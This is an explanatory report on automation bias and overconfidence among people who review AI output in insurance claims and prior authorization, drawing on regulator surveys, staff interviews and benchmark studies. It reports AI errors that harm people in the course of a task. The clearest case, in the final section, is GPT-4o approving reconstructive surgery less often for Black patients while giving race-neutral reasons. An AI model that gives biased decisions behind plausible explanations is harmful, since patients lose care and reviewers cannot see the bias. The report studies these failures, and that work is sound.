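# Automation bias and overconfidence among people who review AI output in insurance claims

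## How AI is used in claims review and what the human reviewer is meant to do

Insurance companies use AI software to read and summarise claim files, recommend decisions, flag possible fraud and draft letters. The software makes mistakes, so insurers usually require a person to approve its output before it takes effect, an arrangement commonly called "human in the loop". Reviewers may miss mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. They may also be overconfident about how well they understand the software or can spot its errors.

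Claims reviewers decide or check claims and coverage requests. They include adjusters at motor insurers, and nurse reviewers, medical directors and claims examiners at health insurers, which often hire contractors for the same tasks. Much of the work in health insurance is utilization review, in which an insurer decides whether to pay for care that a clinician has recommended or given. Utilization review before treatment is called prior authorization. A decision to refuse a request, or to approve less than the clinician asked for, is called an adverse determination.

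### A prior authorization request

Suppose a surgeon wants to operate on a patient's knee, and the insurer will pay only if the patient has first tried six weeks of physiotherapy. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) describes, step by step, what happens next. MACPAC is the commission that advises the US Congress on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes.

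AI can be used before the insurer receives a request. Software in the surgeon's office can check whether the operation needs approval, pull facts from the patient's electronic record and write the request. In one case report that MACPAC cites, generative AI reduced the time needed to draft a letter for orthopaedic surgery to 10 minutes, from between one and two hours. The insurer's reviewer may therefore be reading AI-written text before the insurer's own tools have processed the file.

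Those tools start at intake. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, asked health insurers what their vendors' software does. NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* includes a detailed answer about one vendor, Cohere. Cohere's software turns faxes into structured data, splits the record into blocks by subject, extracts items such as clinical indications and retrieves passages on demand. The automatic approval rules use the results, and the clinician who reviews the file by hand sees them on screen. If the software misses a physiotherapy note on page 60 of a scanned fax, the note is missing from what both the rules and the clinician work from.

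Next, the system determines whether a person will look at the request. A set of rules can compare the extracted facts with the insurer's criteria and approve the request if they match. Cohere's software can also use past requests that clinicians reviewed to estimate the probability that this one meets the standard of medical necessity, and approve it if that probability is above a preset threshold. Requests that the software does not approve go to a reviewer. Another model may choose the reviewer, so that a pharmacist gets the drug requests.

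The reviewer can approve the operation, approve less than the provider requested, ask for more documents, or deny the request. A person signs this decision, as the law often requires. The states and insurers that MACPAC interviewed consistently said that their tools only approve requests or refer them, and that a human reviews every denial, although one state reported automatic denials on administrative grounds, such as an incomplete form, with a notice to the provider to resubmit. After a denial, generative AI may draft the explanation, so the reviewer can be signing reasons that software wrote.

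The software in this design approves the easy requests itself, so the reviewer sees only the rest and can take a file's arrival as a sign that something is wrong with the request. A mistaken automatic approval costs the insurer money, but a mistaken denial harms the patient, and the reviewer is the only check on it before an appeal.

### A motor or property claim

A driver whose car has been hit may report the accident to a chatbot. Software then sorts the claim, fast-tracking routine cases and sending difficult ones to people. It can estimate repair costs from photographs, process receipts and, if someone was hurt, summarise medical files that run to hundreds of pages. TechSpot, drawing partly on reporting by Wired, describes these uses. NAIC's *Testimony of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners* (2025) adds fraud detection and help in setting the settlement amount.

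The adjuster's job is to establish what happened, whether the policy covers it and what the loss is worth, then approve or refuse payment. With these tools, the adjuster starts with a category, a summary and a price already in the file. Ahmad Jackson, who worked in the claims department of a large insurer when it introduced AI at the first report of a loss, told Wired that the system often put claims in the wrong category. Adjusters had to move the files to the right department and deal with faulty summaries. Sandy Avina, a former adjuster, described two other problems in TechSpot. A smudge on a lawyer's document can lead the software to invent content, and a summary that omits an important medical detail can lead to the wrong payout. These are individual accounts without error rates, but they show what a reviewer would need to check.

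Some claims may never reach an adjuster. Lemonade, an insurer that built its claims system around automation, said that its chatbot took 96% of first reports by the end of 2025 and that automation handled about 55% of all claims. The 55% figure does not separate paid claims from refused ones.

### Rules, predictions and generated text

Reviewers need to know what kind of software output they are checking, because different kinds fail in different ways.

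A rules-based algorithm is a chain of if-then statements written in advance, such as "if the diagnosis is X and the patient has had six weeks of physiotherapy, approve." The reviewer can check whether the input facts are right and whether the rule matches the policy. An error in the rule itself is harder to see from a single file, because the rule treats every similar file in the same wrong way. A patients' advocate told MACPAC of a coding error in one state's algorithm that led to denials for large numbers of people.

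A predictive model uses patterns in historical data to produce a score, such as an 80% chance that a request meets the criteria or that a claim is fraudulent. The reviewer can't check that score against any particular line in the file. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) points out that such models give little information about why a particular request was approved or denied, which makes the result hard to challenge. It also warns that a model trained on an insurer's past decisions can treat old wrongful denials as correct answers. A reviewer can do little more with a score than judge the file independently and see whether the two agree.

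Generative AI, which includes the large language models behind chatbots, produces new text such as summaries, rationales and letters. In principle this is the easiest output to check, because the reviewer can compare it with the source documents. A reviewer can check whether a sentence is invented by looking for its source, but can find out what a summary has left out only by reading the record, which is the work the insurer bought the summary to save.

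Real systems combine several types of software. For example, language software can wrongly extract "no physiotherapy on record", a rule can then correctly apply the six-week criterion to that error, and generative AI can write a fluent paragraph explaining the result. A reviewer who checks only the reasoning will find nothing wrong, because every step after the extraction is sound.

### How many insurers use these tools

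Sixteen states sent out the NAIC's health survey in October 2024, with answers due in January 2025. Of the 93 insurers that took part, 78 (84%) said they used AI somewhere in their operations. Mello and colleagues report from the survey that 37% of insurers used AI for prior authorization, 44% for claims adjudication (deciding what to pay on a submitted claim) and 56% for utilization management.

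These three figures appear to overstate use at the time. The NAIC counted tools in production separately from tools insurers expected to have within a year, and the published percentages match the sum of the two.

| Area | In production | Expected within a year | Both, as share of 93 | In production only, as share of 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 18 | 16 | 37% | 19% |
| Claims adjudication | 31 | 10 | 44% | 33% |
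| Utilization, severity and quality management | 42 | 10 | 56% | 45% |

The regulators' own memorandum, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), gives different rates of production use for the same three areas: 29%, 62% and 70%. Those rates match the table if you exclude insurers that had no plans for AI in the area concerned.

The utilization management figure also includes much AI use unrelated to denying care. Of the 54 insurers in the individual market that used AI for utilization management, or were planning or exploring it, 42 named preventing hospital readmissions. Only 24 named prospective review, which happens before treatment, and 14 named concurrent review, which happens during treatment.

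Of 76 insurers in the individual market, 52 used, planned to use or were exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and 29 of those had it in production. Only nine used, planned to use or were exploring it to review requests for denial, and four of those had it in production. This fits what insurers told MACPAC, although "reviewing for denial" does not specify who makes the final decision.

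The NAIC also asked insurers what share of their AI models run without human intervention. Of 84 responses, 54 put it at zero. Fifty-seven companies used models that suggest an answer to a person, and 65 used models that supply information without suggesting an answer. One insurer called the question "a very poorly worded inquiry". The objection was reasonable, because the question asked for a percentage of algorithms, so a spelling checker could count as much as a tool that screens every surgical request.

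All of these counts leave out fixed, preprogrammed rules, the oldest kind of automation, because the survey's definition of AI excluded them. MACPAC's interviewees mentioned these tools most often.

Figures for other lines of insurance are older, from surveys in 2022 and 2023. Humphreys reports that 88% of motor insurers and 70% of home insurers were using AI, or were planning or exploring its use. These surveys also left out some simpler statistical models that the health survey included. In the NAIC's survey of 194 home insurers, claims was the most common use of AI, reported by 54%, while 42% reported using it in fraud detection.

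More recent surveys suggest that the use of generative AI is growing fast. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the European Union's insurance supervisor, found that nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers in 25 countries were using generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. InsuranceNewsNet's *AI adoption has dramatically changed insurance landscape, expert says* summarises a survey by the investment firm Conning, in which the share of insurers with full adoption of large language models rose from 3% to 32% in a year. The NAIC's health figures are almost two years old, so current use is probably higher. But all these figures come from companies' accounts of their software, and they do not show how many files a reviewer sees with a recommendation attached or how often the reviewer disagrees.

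### How a reviewer can go wrong

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. An *error of commission* is following automated advice that is wrong. For example, the software reports that a patient has had no physiotherapy and recommends denying an operation, and the nurse denies it even though a note of the physiotherapy is in the file. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the software did not flag it, as when an examiner pays a duplicate bill because no fraud alert appeared.

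*Anchoring* is a related effect in which people's later judgement shifts towards the first answer or summary they see. A medical director who has just read "conservative treatment not documented" may find an ambiguous physiotherapy note unconvincing, even though it would have satisfied her had she read it first. Anchoring can occur without an explicit recommendation. Mello and colleagues worry that AI summaries may give reviewers a preconceived notion of the right answer before they open the record.

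A reviewer should agree with the software when it is right, so agreement alone doesn't prove bias. This makes the most common statistic, the *override rate*, hard to interpret. It is the share of AI recommendations that human reviewers change, and a rate of 2% could come from an excellent tool or from reviewers who have stopped reading the claims. The *overturn rate*, the share of appealed denials that are reversed in whole or in part, covers only the small fraction of denials that someone appeals. One insurer told the NAIC that its monitoring can include tracking how long decisions take, to detect possible automation bias among people who rely on AI output. Very fast decisions are suspicious, but reviewers who take longer can still be anchored to the AI's recommendation.

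*Overconfidence* means rating one's understanding, accuracy or ability to catch errors above their measured level. An adjuster is overconfident if she believes she catches nine in ten bad repair estimates but catches only five. *Calibration* is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. If an examiner says he is 90% sure of each of 100 decisions, about 90 should be correct. If only 70 are, he is poorly calibrated.

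### Confident about what?

"Confidence in AI" can mean confidence in the tool's accuracy, in one's own understanding of it, or in one's own ability to catch its mistakes. The same person can have one kind without another. An adjuster may think the photo-estimate software is poor and still be sure she catches every bad estimate. A nurse may know how a language model can drop a fact from a summary and still miss the dropped fact in the fortieth file of the day.

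Trust in a tool, understanding of it and the ability to catch its errors need different measurements. Judging whether trust is justified means comparing it with the tool's error rate on similar files. Measuring understanding requires a knowledge test, because people who misunderstand a system may not realise it. Measuring error-catching requires giving reviewers files with known mistakes and counting how many they find. A survey in which staff say they trust a tool or feel comfortable using it provides none of these measurements. An experiment that finds people following bad advice does not show whether they expected to notice such errors.

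The case for human review as a safeguard depends on reviewers catching errors. Better understanding and a more realistic view of the tool's accuracy may each help them do so, but neither guarantees it. Reviewers also need time to read the record and the authority to disagree with the tool afterward.

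## Interviews and surveys: what staff know about the tools and how confident they are

The best-known evidence that people who handle insurance paperwork misunderstand AI comes from Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues reported it in *The AI Arms Race In Health Insurance Utilization Review* (Health Affairs, January 2026) and repeated it in their policy brief in February. The staff they describe prepare requests to insurers but do not decide whether to approve them.

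### What the Stanford interviewers learned

Before Stanford Health Care decides whether to go ahead with a proposed use of AI, it conducts a review that includes an ethical assessment by HEAL-AI, a Stanford research group to which all four authors belong. According to HEAL-AI's *Our Process*, the team first learns how the tool works and where it would fit into the hospital's routine. It then interviews eight to ten people: the developers and clinicians proposing the tool, its current or future users, and patients. The interviews are semi-structured, so the interviewer can follow up on answers but has a list of topics, including the tool's benefits and risks, bias, privacy, cost and how people interact with the software. The team sorts the transcripts by theme, shows a draft report to a panel of patients and a panel of AI ethics experts, and sends the final version to the committee that decides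 on the project. It aims to finish within 30 days.

This is a sensible way to find problems before a hospital starts using a tool, but it can't show how common those problems are. If the groups are about equal in size, each assessment includes only about three users. Some may never have used the tool, because HEAL-AI assessments include prospective users when no pilot is running. The interviews also explore people's perceptions of a tool rather than testing what they know about it.

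From these assessments, Mello and colleagues report that some administrative staff who prepare coverage requests had a very limited understanding of how generative AI works and of its weaknesses. *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*, Becker's trade-press summary of the journal article, adds that some staff were unaware of bias or other weaknesses in AI. Neither account gives the number of staff interviewed, how many had a limited understanding or which tools they were discussing.

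HEAL-AI's *Resources* lists a sample assessment of software that predicts whether the hospital could successfully challenge an insurance denial, then drafts the letter. Mello described similar tools in a podcast interview, Stanford Medicine's *Michelle Mello on AI, Insurance Denials, and the Future of Health Policy* (2026). She said that about half of appealed denials are overturned, but Stanford doesn't have enough people to appeal every denial. One tool therefore picks the denials most likely to be reversed, and another finds the missing information in the patient's record and drafts the appeal. An employee who doesn't know that generative AI can invent facts might send an insurer a letter describing a treatment the patient never had.

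The finding is believable within limits, since an interviewer can learn in a short conversation that someone has never heard of a language model inventing facts. But "understanding" can mean different things in interview studies, and people can know what a tool is useful for without knowing how it fails. *Artificial intelligence machine learning-driven outpatient appointment management* reports interviews with seven staff who worked with an AI appointment tool and describes them as having a good understanding of AI's potential usefulness. Five of the seven raised no concerns under the theme "understanding and hesitancy".

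A claim of overconfidence also needs evidence of confidence, because an employee who knows little about generative AI may be well aware of that, and may check every line or ask a colleague for help. None of the published accounts of the Stanford work (the policy brief, Becker's summary and Stanford's own news article) reports that staff felt sure of their understanding or their ability to catch errors. The team had reason to look for such confidence, since *Healthcare AI*, a page from Stanford Impact Labs, one of the project's funders, lists users' over-reliance on model output among the known problems of AI in medicine.

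### How a finding about hospital staff became one about insurers

Mello and colleagues suggest that insurers' claims staff "may similarly lack AI literacy" and may struggle to detect errors in AI output, partly because they often lack clinical expertise and work under extreme time pressure. They add that uncorrected errors could make the tools worse over time, since the underlying models learn from the output that users accept. *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026), the university's own news article from Stanford Health Policy, likewise says the researchers worry that insurance staff understand AI poorly.

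The worry is reasonable because hospital and insurance staff both match facts from medical records to an insurer's criteria, often without clinical training, and both now work with text that AI has written. But the jobs differ in ways that could make insurers' reviewers better or worse at catching mistakes. At an insurer, a nurse or doctor usually reviews a proposed denial on medical grounds, and may spot a medical absurdity that an office worker would miss. But medical training doesn't teach them why a language model drops a fact from a summary. Insurers' reviewers also have less to check the AI against because, as Mello pointed out in the podcast, insurers can't open the hospital's records and have to work from what the hospital sends them.

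Incentives may matter too. Hospital staff want the insurer to approve the request, so they have a reason to notice if the software wrongly reports that a patient has had no physiotherapy. An insurer's reviewer may see the same false report as an ordinary reason to deny the request. How well hospital staff understand AI is therefore weak evidence of how many errors insurers' reviewers will miss.

Some later accounts were less cautious than the researchers. Brink (2026), in *Beyond the AI Arms Race*, wrote that Stanford Health Care staff using AI tools were "often unaware" of potential biases or limitations. The researchers wrote "some", which establishes only that such people exist, not how common they are. Brink is a director at Xsolis, which sells utilization review software to hospitals and insurers. He also wrote that the study "evaluated" 21 AI tools. Xsolis' own page, *Stanford Analysis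 Validates Collaborative AI Approach to Utilization Management*, more carefully calls them examples that the researchers described in a market scan. Such a scan can list what vendors sell without testing whether any of it works.

Economy for Everyone's policy analysis *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems* (2026) also changes who the finding is about. It says Stanford found that insurance claims reviewers could not explain how their AI tools worked, did not know that AI could be biased and could not identify how the tools fail. It treats automation bias among reviewers as confirmed and cites the Stanford article for it, although in Becker's account the article raised this as something that "could be another issue". It also gives 84% as the share of large insurers that lack processes for monitoring AI, but in the NAIC's survey, 84% was the share of health insurers that used AI at all.

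The HEAL-AI interviews about tools at Stanford Health Care were with the people who proposed them, the people who would use them and the hospital's patients. A reader who saw only this version would wrongly think that researchers had studied insurers' reviewers and found them ignorant.

### Whether adjusters trust the software

Comments from claims workers suggest that they distrust AI. Glassdoor, a website where workers review their employers, analysed comments about AI posted between June 2025 and May 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Glassdoor* (2026), 98% of claims adjusters' comments were critical, compared with 81% across the insurance industry and 53% across all jobs.

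Glassdoor's 98% is a share of the comments that mentioned AI in reviews people chose to write, not a share of answers to a survey question. Claims Journal doesn't report how many of these comments there were. If 1,000 adjusters posted reviews and 50 mentioned AI, 49 of them to complain about it, the result would be 98%, even though fewer than 5% of the reviewers had complained about AI. An adjuster whose software works well has little reason to mention it in a review about pay and managers.

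This self-selection can't easily explain the whole result, because workers in other jobs also choose what to write about and were much less critical. Adjusters had another reason to be angry, because employment in the sector fell 21% between May 2025 and May 2026, according to government figures cited by TechSpot. Chris Martin, Glassdoor's senior economist, said criticism of AI often rises when workers fear for their jobs or believe a company is forcing unreliable technology on workers and customers.

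The sample comments in Claims Journal fit his explanation. One worker wrote that AI had replaced thousands of people, and another that the company was tracking and forcing individual use of AI. These complaints about employers could apply even if the software made no mistakes. Other comments concern accuracy. One worker felt "dubious about the accuracy of some claim activities", and another described spending 15 to 20 minutes correcting AI mistakes because supervisors "don't verify anything". The 98% figure combines all these grievances, so it doesn't measure the share of adjusters who distrust AI output.

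In 2025, the trade publication PropertyCasualty360 conducted a survey, commissioned by Wisedocs, that asked directly about trust. Wisedocs sells insurers an AI system for summarising medical records, with human experts to check the output. Mingopoulos reports in *Highlights from Wisedocs’ AI in Claims Survey Report* that 65 claims professionals answered, including adjusters, managers and service providers.

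| Trust in AI output | AI alone | After experts validate it |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high | 16% | 60% |
| High | 2% | 22% |

In a sample of 65, the 2% with high trust in AI alone is one person, and the 22% is 14 people. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way for the 16% and twelve for the 60%. This sample was not random, as the respondents came from PropertyCasualty360's audience, according to *The Claims Industry’s AI Trust Paradox*, an article in Insurance Thought Leadership by Wisedocs' chief executive, Connor Atchison.

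The rise from about ten people to 39 is too large to dismiss as chance, but the question may have encouraged it. Mingopoulos says the question asked how people's trust levels change when experts validate AI output, which implies that they should change. Neither of Wisedocs' articles gives the exact wording. Wisedocs also sells expert validation, so it benefits from this answer.

Much of the distrust came from people with little experience of the tools. In the survey, 58% of respondents said they didn't use AI or weren't sure whether their organisation did. Atchison reports that 37% (about 24 people) used AI occasionally. A third of these occasional users had medium or high trust in AI alone, compared with none of those who neither used AI nor planned to. Using the software may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more willing to use it.

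### What clinicians say they know

Neither the Glassdoor comments nor the Wisedocs answers show how well claims workers understand AI. The closest comparable group to be asked about this directly is clinicians who treat patients. In *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Training Needs for AI in Primary Care*, Vimalananda, Kragen and Leibowitz (2026) surveyed primary care clinicians at the Veterans Health Administration, the US government's health system for former members of the military. In October 2025 they invited a random sample of 1,000 and reached 989, of whom 170 replied (17.2%). Of the 170, 105 were physicians and the rest were nurse practitioners, physician assistants and similar professionals. These clinicians don't review claims, but insurers' nurse reviewers and medical directors have comparable professional training.

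The survey included two statements about knowledge of AI:

| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel confident describing potential sources of bias in AI applications" | 36.5% | 41.8% | 21.2% |
| Has "a good grasp of the ethical issues" that using AI may raise | 47.6% | 32.9% | 18.8% |

The answers measure confidence, so a clinician who agreed with the first statement may still have been wrong about where bias comes from, and one who chose "neutral" may have been modest. The researchers also asked for a definition of AI in a few words. Very few people gave a technical one. Some described a use, such as summarising a visit, or gave an opinion, such as "a time saver", and one guessed that AI was something like ChatGPT. These replies suggest limited technical knowledge, but they're a poor guide to performance, since a clinician can spot a false statement in a patient's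 notes without being able to define AI.

Only 45 of the 170 clinicians reported any training in AI, formal or informal, and the sources they named included YouTube. Since 62 felt confident describing sources of bias, at least 17 of those had reported no training. They may have learned from experience or reading, but they would be an obvious group to test for overconfidence. Older clinicians also tended to be more confident about bias, which doesn't necessarily mean they knew more about it.

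Most of the clinicians seemed aware that they had more to learn. Training was a moderate or high priority for 88.2%, and 58.8% put learning to evaluate AI output for accuracy, safety and bias among their top three training needs. Those who want to learn this probably don't think they have mastered it, so judging by their own answers, they seem less overconfident than reviewers are usually said to be.

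Of the 170 respondents, 113 used AI at work and 117 were moderately or very apprehensive about the accuracy of its output, so at least 60 were in both groups. Most respondents (70.6%) felt more enthusiastic than apprehensive about AI, though the sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, since more than 80% described themselves as early adopters of new technology. Still, the overlap shows that people can use a tool regularly, and even like it, while doubting its accuracy.

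If clinicians who volunteer for an AI survey are mostly unsure about bias, an insurer's reviewer may not understand it either, even with a medical licence. Insurers' reviewers might have answered the survey differently, though, because an insurer may train its staff better or worse than the Veterans Health Administration does.

### Can people distrust AI and still be overconfident?

Adjusters complain that AI gets things wrong, while critics of insurers warn that reviewers trust it too much and overestimate their ability to supervise it. These descriptions are mostly about different people. The Wisedocs respondents came from the audience of a property and casualty publication, and the adjusters whom TechSpot quotes described accident reports, lawyers' documents and payouts. Warnings about automation bias in utilization review concern the nurses, doctors and other staff who review requests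 at health insurers. We can infer little about how a medical director feels about a summary of a patient's record from a motor adjuster's distrust of an AI intake system.

Some tools' mistakes are also much easier to notice than others'. Ahmad Jackson, the former claims worker who described AI putting claims in the wrong category, knew about the errors because adjusters had to move the files. He still thought AI was suitable for simple administrative tasks, such as extending a claimant's car rental. A summary that leaves out a diagnosis doesn't create extra work the way a misfiled claim does, and it makes the file look simpler than it is. An adjuster could therefore learn to distrust the sorting software but keep accepting the summaries, even if both were wrong equally often.

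Health reviewers may get even less feedback. So few patients appeal that a reviewer could wrongly deny the same kind of request for years and rarely hear about it.

Respondents to the Wisedocs survey seemed to expect the most from the tools whose mistakes are hardest to see. When asked where AI could help, 69% chose document automation and data extraction, and 31% chose support for claims decisions. Atchison concludes that claims professionals want AI to do the groundwork and leave the judgement calls to them, but those calls depend on the facts that the extraction software supplies. Respondents may expect a tool to help without trusting each of its outputs, and the published results don't break trust down by type of tool.

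Self-selection exaggerates the contrast. Glassdoor's figure leaves out adjusters who had nothing to say about AI, while the Veterans survey probably attracted people who like new technology. Random samples might show less hostile adjusters and less keen clinicians. But selection probably doesn't explain all the distrust, because most of the occasional users in the Wisedocs survey also had little trust in AI alone.

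One explanation is that people distrust the software but trust the human check. The same 65 people answered both of Wisedocs' questions, and at least 40% of them moved from low trust to medium or high trust once experts validated the output. These answers are consistent if people expect the software to make mistakes and experts to catch them. Whether that trust in experts is overconfident depends on how many mistakes they catch, which Wisedocs did not measure. The question also concerned experts in general, and people may rate an unnamed expert more highly than they rate themselves at the end of a long day. Not everyone in the industry trusts the checking, as the complaint about supervisors who "don't verify anything" shows.

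Ordinary work could also make a sceptical reviewer overconfident. An adjuster who corrects five bad summaries in a week remembers five successes but doesn't know how many errors she missed. Each mistake she catches gives her more reason to distrust the tool and to feel confident in her own checking. This is only a guess about how confidence develops.

People may also follow AI advice without trusting it or feeling confident. In the podcast, Mello said that a reviewer who receives a preliminary denial with a reason attached can accept it with little effort, but reversing it means going into the file and finding grounds to disagree. She added that people tend to confirm an earlier conclusion, especially when it matches what they already believe about a treatment or a patient. Her host, the Stanford physician Euan Ashley, suggested that fluent, well-punctuated text makes this worse because people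 read it less critically. Neither offered evidence from insurers' reviewers, but the effort of disagreeing could by itself lead reviewers to accept a decision they doubt.

Work pressures could have the same effect. Mello said many health plans have to decide requests within seven days, and sometimes within 48 or 72 hours. The Glassdoor comments also include complaints about being required to use AI. A rushed reviewer might approve an AI-written denial while suspecting it is wrong. This failure would not come from overconfidence, so training that only warned reviewers about AI's mistakes would do little to fix it.

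## Tests of the tools: the errors a reviewer would have to catch

A reviewer can catch some AI errors by reading a single file, such as a summary that gives the wrong date for an operation when the surgeon's note gives the right one. Other errors appear only when someone compares many files, because each decision looks reasonable by itself. Technical tests of AI on claims and coverage requests have found both kinds, including weaknesses that some of the Stanford staff discussed in the last section did not know about. Most of these tests used invented patients or claims, and few examined software that an insurer was already using.

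### Summaries of medical records

Clinicians at Stanford Health Care use a tool called ChatEHR to ask questions about a patient's record. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) examined 719 summaries that ChatEHR wrote between September and December 2025. They estimated an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. They defined a hallucination as a statement with no support in the record, such as a procedure that nobody documented, and an inaccuracy as a statement that contradicts the record, such as a lab result of 5.0 where the record has 3.5.

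Software counted the errors. It first split each summary and the patient's record into overlapping 500-character passages. For each summary passage, it retrieved up to 200 record passages closest in meaning, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether they supported every fact in the summary passage. A second prompt sorted the unsupported facts into hallucinations and inaccuracies.

The estimate could be too high or too low. A true statement counts as a hallucination if the search misses the page that supports it, and a wrong number goes uncounted if Gemini fails to flag it. The method also can't count omissions, because it only checks whether the record supports what the summary says. A summary that left out six weeks of physiotherapy but got everything else right would score zero errors.

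About half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so the other half must have averaged more than three and a half. When people checked summaries from an earlier pilot, they mostly found events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions attributed to the wrong person and mistaken inferences about the care plan, such as tests for a lung problem described as tests for a heart problem. A reviewer could find any of these errors in a single file by checking the source, but a reviewer at an insurer could do so only if the hospital had sent the relevant page.

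Stanford's rate may not apply to claim files, because quality depends heavily on the task. In two other Stanford pilots, two-thirds of the summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, compared with one-eighth of the draft shift summaries for nurses.

### Letters requesting coverage

AI did well at writing prior authorization letters, though the tests were easier than the same work in a hospital. Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, had three models each write letters for 45 invented patients. The prompts supplied the diagnosis, the requested treatment and the full treatment history, but left out the insurer's criteria. On a 12-point scale covering clinical accuracy, argument and structure, the models' average scores ranged from 11.69 to 11.98. The researchers found no invented clinical facts in the 135 letters, but they checked only five in detail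 by hand, and the prompts left the models little to guess.

The letters were much weaker on administrative details:

| Letters (out of 45) that included | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing codes | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| How long the authorization should last | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Where the treatment would take place | 0 | 12 | 7 |

The prompt called for a complete letter but did not list these items, so a better prompt or a fixed form might supply most of them. A missing billing code is also about the easiest error for an insurer's staff to notice. It may delay the request, but it is unlikely to mislead anyone about the patient.

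Wrong details are harder to spot than missing ones. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 29 letters that ChatGPT-5 wrote for kidney medicines. They rated the clinical reasoning as strong in 26 and found a false statement in only one, which cited a trial of an anaemia drug as evidence for a drug that lowers phosphate. But six letters had incorrect diagnosis codes. The most common mistake was coding kidney disease as stage 3b when the test results indicated the milder stage 3a. A reviewer could catch this from a single file if she compared the code with the test result and knew the cutoff between the stages.

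### Decisions about coverage and payment

To decide a claim, the software must apply many rules to the same facts. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models on 3,780 synthetic motor, property and health claims. The models were right about whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases. When the amount also had to be correct, their scores fell to between 48% and 73%. Four claims experts made the right payment decision in 97% of a sample of the cases. This comparison may overstate the experts' advantage, because they had a list of the individual rules and the models made their payment decisions without it.

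The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged 95.5% of individual rules correctly, about the same as the experts' 94.0%, but it got every rule right in only 36.9% of cases. The average case involved about 23 rules. If errors fell at random, a model that was 95.5% accurate on each rule would get all 23 right about 35% of the time.

In 48% to 67% of cases, depending on the model, the software got at least one rule wrong but still reached the right decision about whether to pay. A reviewer who agrees with the decision has little reason to check every rule behind it. If the software showed its judgement on each rule, she could find the mistake, but she would probably sign off before she did. The same mistake could produce a wrong decision on another claim that depended on that rule.

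Models also make decisions when the file doesn't contain enough information. Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, tested six models on South Korea's rules for paying for cancer drugs. For each of 74 drug regimens, they wrote one case that qualified, one that didn't and one that lacked a fact needed to decide. Overall accuracy was between 77.9% and 88.7%. The models correctly identified at least 86% of the cases with a clear answer, but only 45% to 70% of the cases that lacked a necessary fact.

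Of the six models' 235 wrong answers, 196 were decisions on cases with missing information, and in 188 of those the model decided that the patient qualified. If insurers' tools fail in the same way, this error will cost insurers money more often than it deprives patients of treatment. To catch it, a reviewer has to go through the required conditions and notice that the file has no information about one of them.

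In *χ-Bench*, Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents, which are models that can operate software on their own, whole jobs at a simulated insurer. An agent had to take in a request, check the policy, pass the case through nurse and physician review, and issue a decision. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, completed 41.3% of its attempts. An attempt failed if the agent missed any required step, so a failed attempt didn't necessarily end in a wrong decision. The researchers also had no strong human baseline.

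The reasons for failure are more useful to a reviewer than the success rate. Chen and colleagues classified 5,886 failed attempts, including some at hospital and care management tasks. Poor clinical reasoning accounted for 35.4%, unfinished work for 23.3%, misread policies for 13.2% and hallucination for 0.8%. Anyone who opens the case can see unfinished work, and a reviewer can find a misread policy by comparing the decision with the policy's wording. But agents often had the right evidence and the right rule and applied the rule incorrectly. Every fact in such a file is correct, so a reviewer who had learned only to look for invented facts would miss the error. To find it, the reviewer has to make the clinical judgement again.

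### Bias between groups of patients

Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, asked GPT-4o to act as an insurer's medical reviewer. The simulated patients all had the same tongue cancer and needed reconstruction after surgery. GPT-4o could approve either a flap of tissue from the forearm or a skin graft, which is simpler and less expensive. The researchers left out details of the tumour so that either choice would be reasonable, then varied only characteristics such as age, race, income and substance use. They ran 100 simulations for each patient profile, 19,900 in total.

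They also ran a version that described the tumour's extent and said that the surgeon preferred the flap because it should work better.

| Patient | Flap approved, few details | Flap approved, details and surgeon's preference added |
|---|---|---|
| Asian man, 30 | 73% | 99–100% |
| White man, 30 | 60% | 99–100% |
| Black man, 30 | 30% | 99–100% |
| No substance use, 55 | 43% | 100% |
| Smoker, 55 | 18% | 90% |
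| Heavy drinker, 55 | 16% | 77% |
| Illicit drug user, 55 | 28% | 60% |

The added information almost eliminated the differences by race, age and sex. This is encouraging for insurers that receive detailed requests, but the new prompt came close to giving GPT-4o the answer, so the result doesn't show that clinical details alone would remove the bias. The differences by substance use remained. They may have a partly medical basis, since smoking can slow healing, but GPT-4o cited poor healing as a reason for the flap in some patients and against it in others. The results for combinations of race and socioeconomic status are hard to use because the paper's text doesn't match its table.

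In the comparison by age, sex and race, none of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned sex or race. The reasons included that the graft "provides adequate coverage" and that recovery would be faster. A reviewer looking at a single file would find nothing wrong with such a reason.

Suppose an insurer's software showed the same racial disparity across 200 equally borderline requests, 100 from white men and 100 from Black men. It would approve the flap for 60 white patients and 30 Black patients, and refuse it for the other 40 and 70. A reviewer who reads the 110 refusals one at a time can defend each of them, because either operation was reasonable for every patient. She could uphold them all without making an identifiable mistake in any file, and Black patients would still be 75% more likely to be refused.

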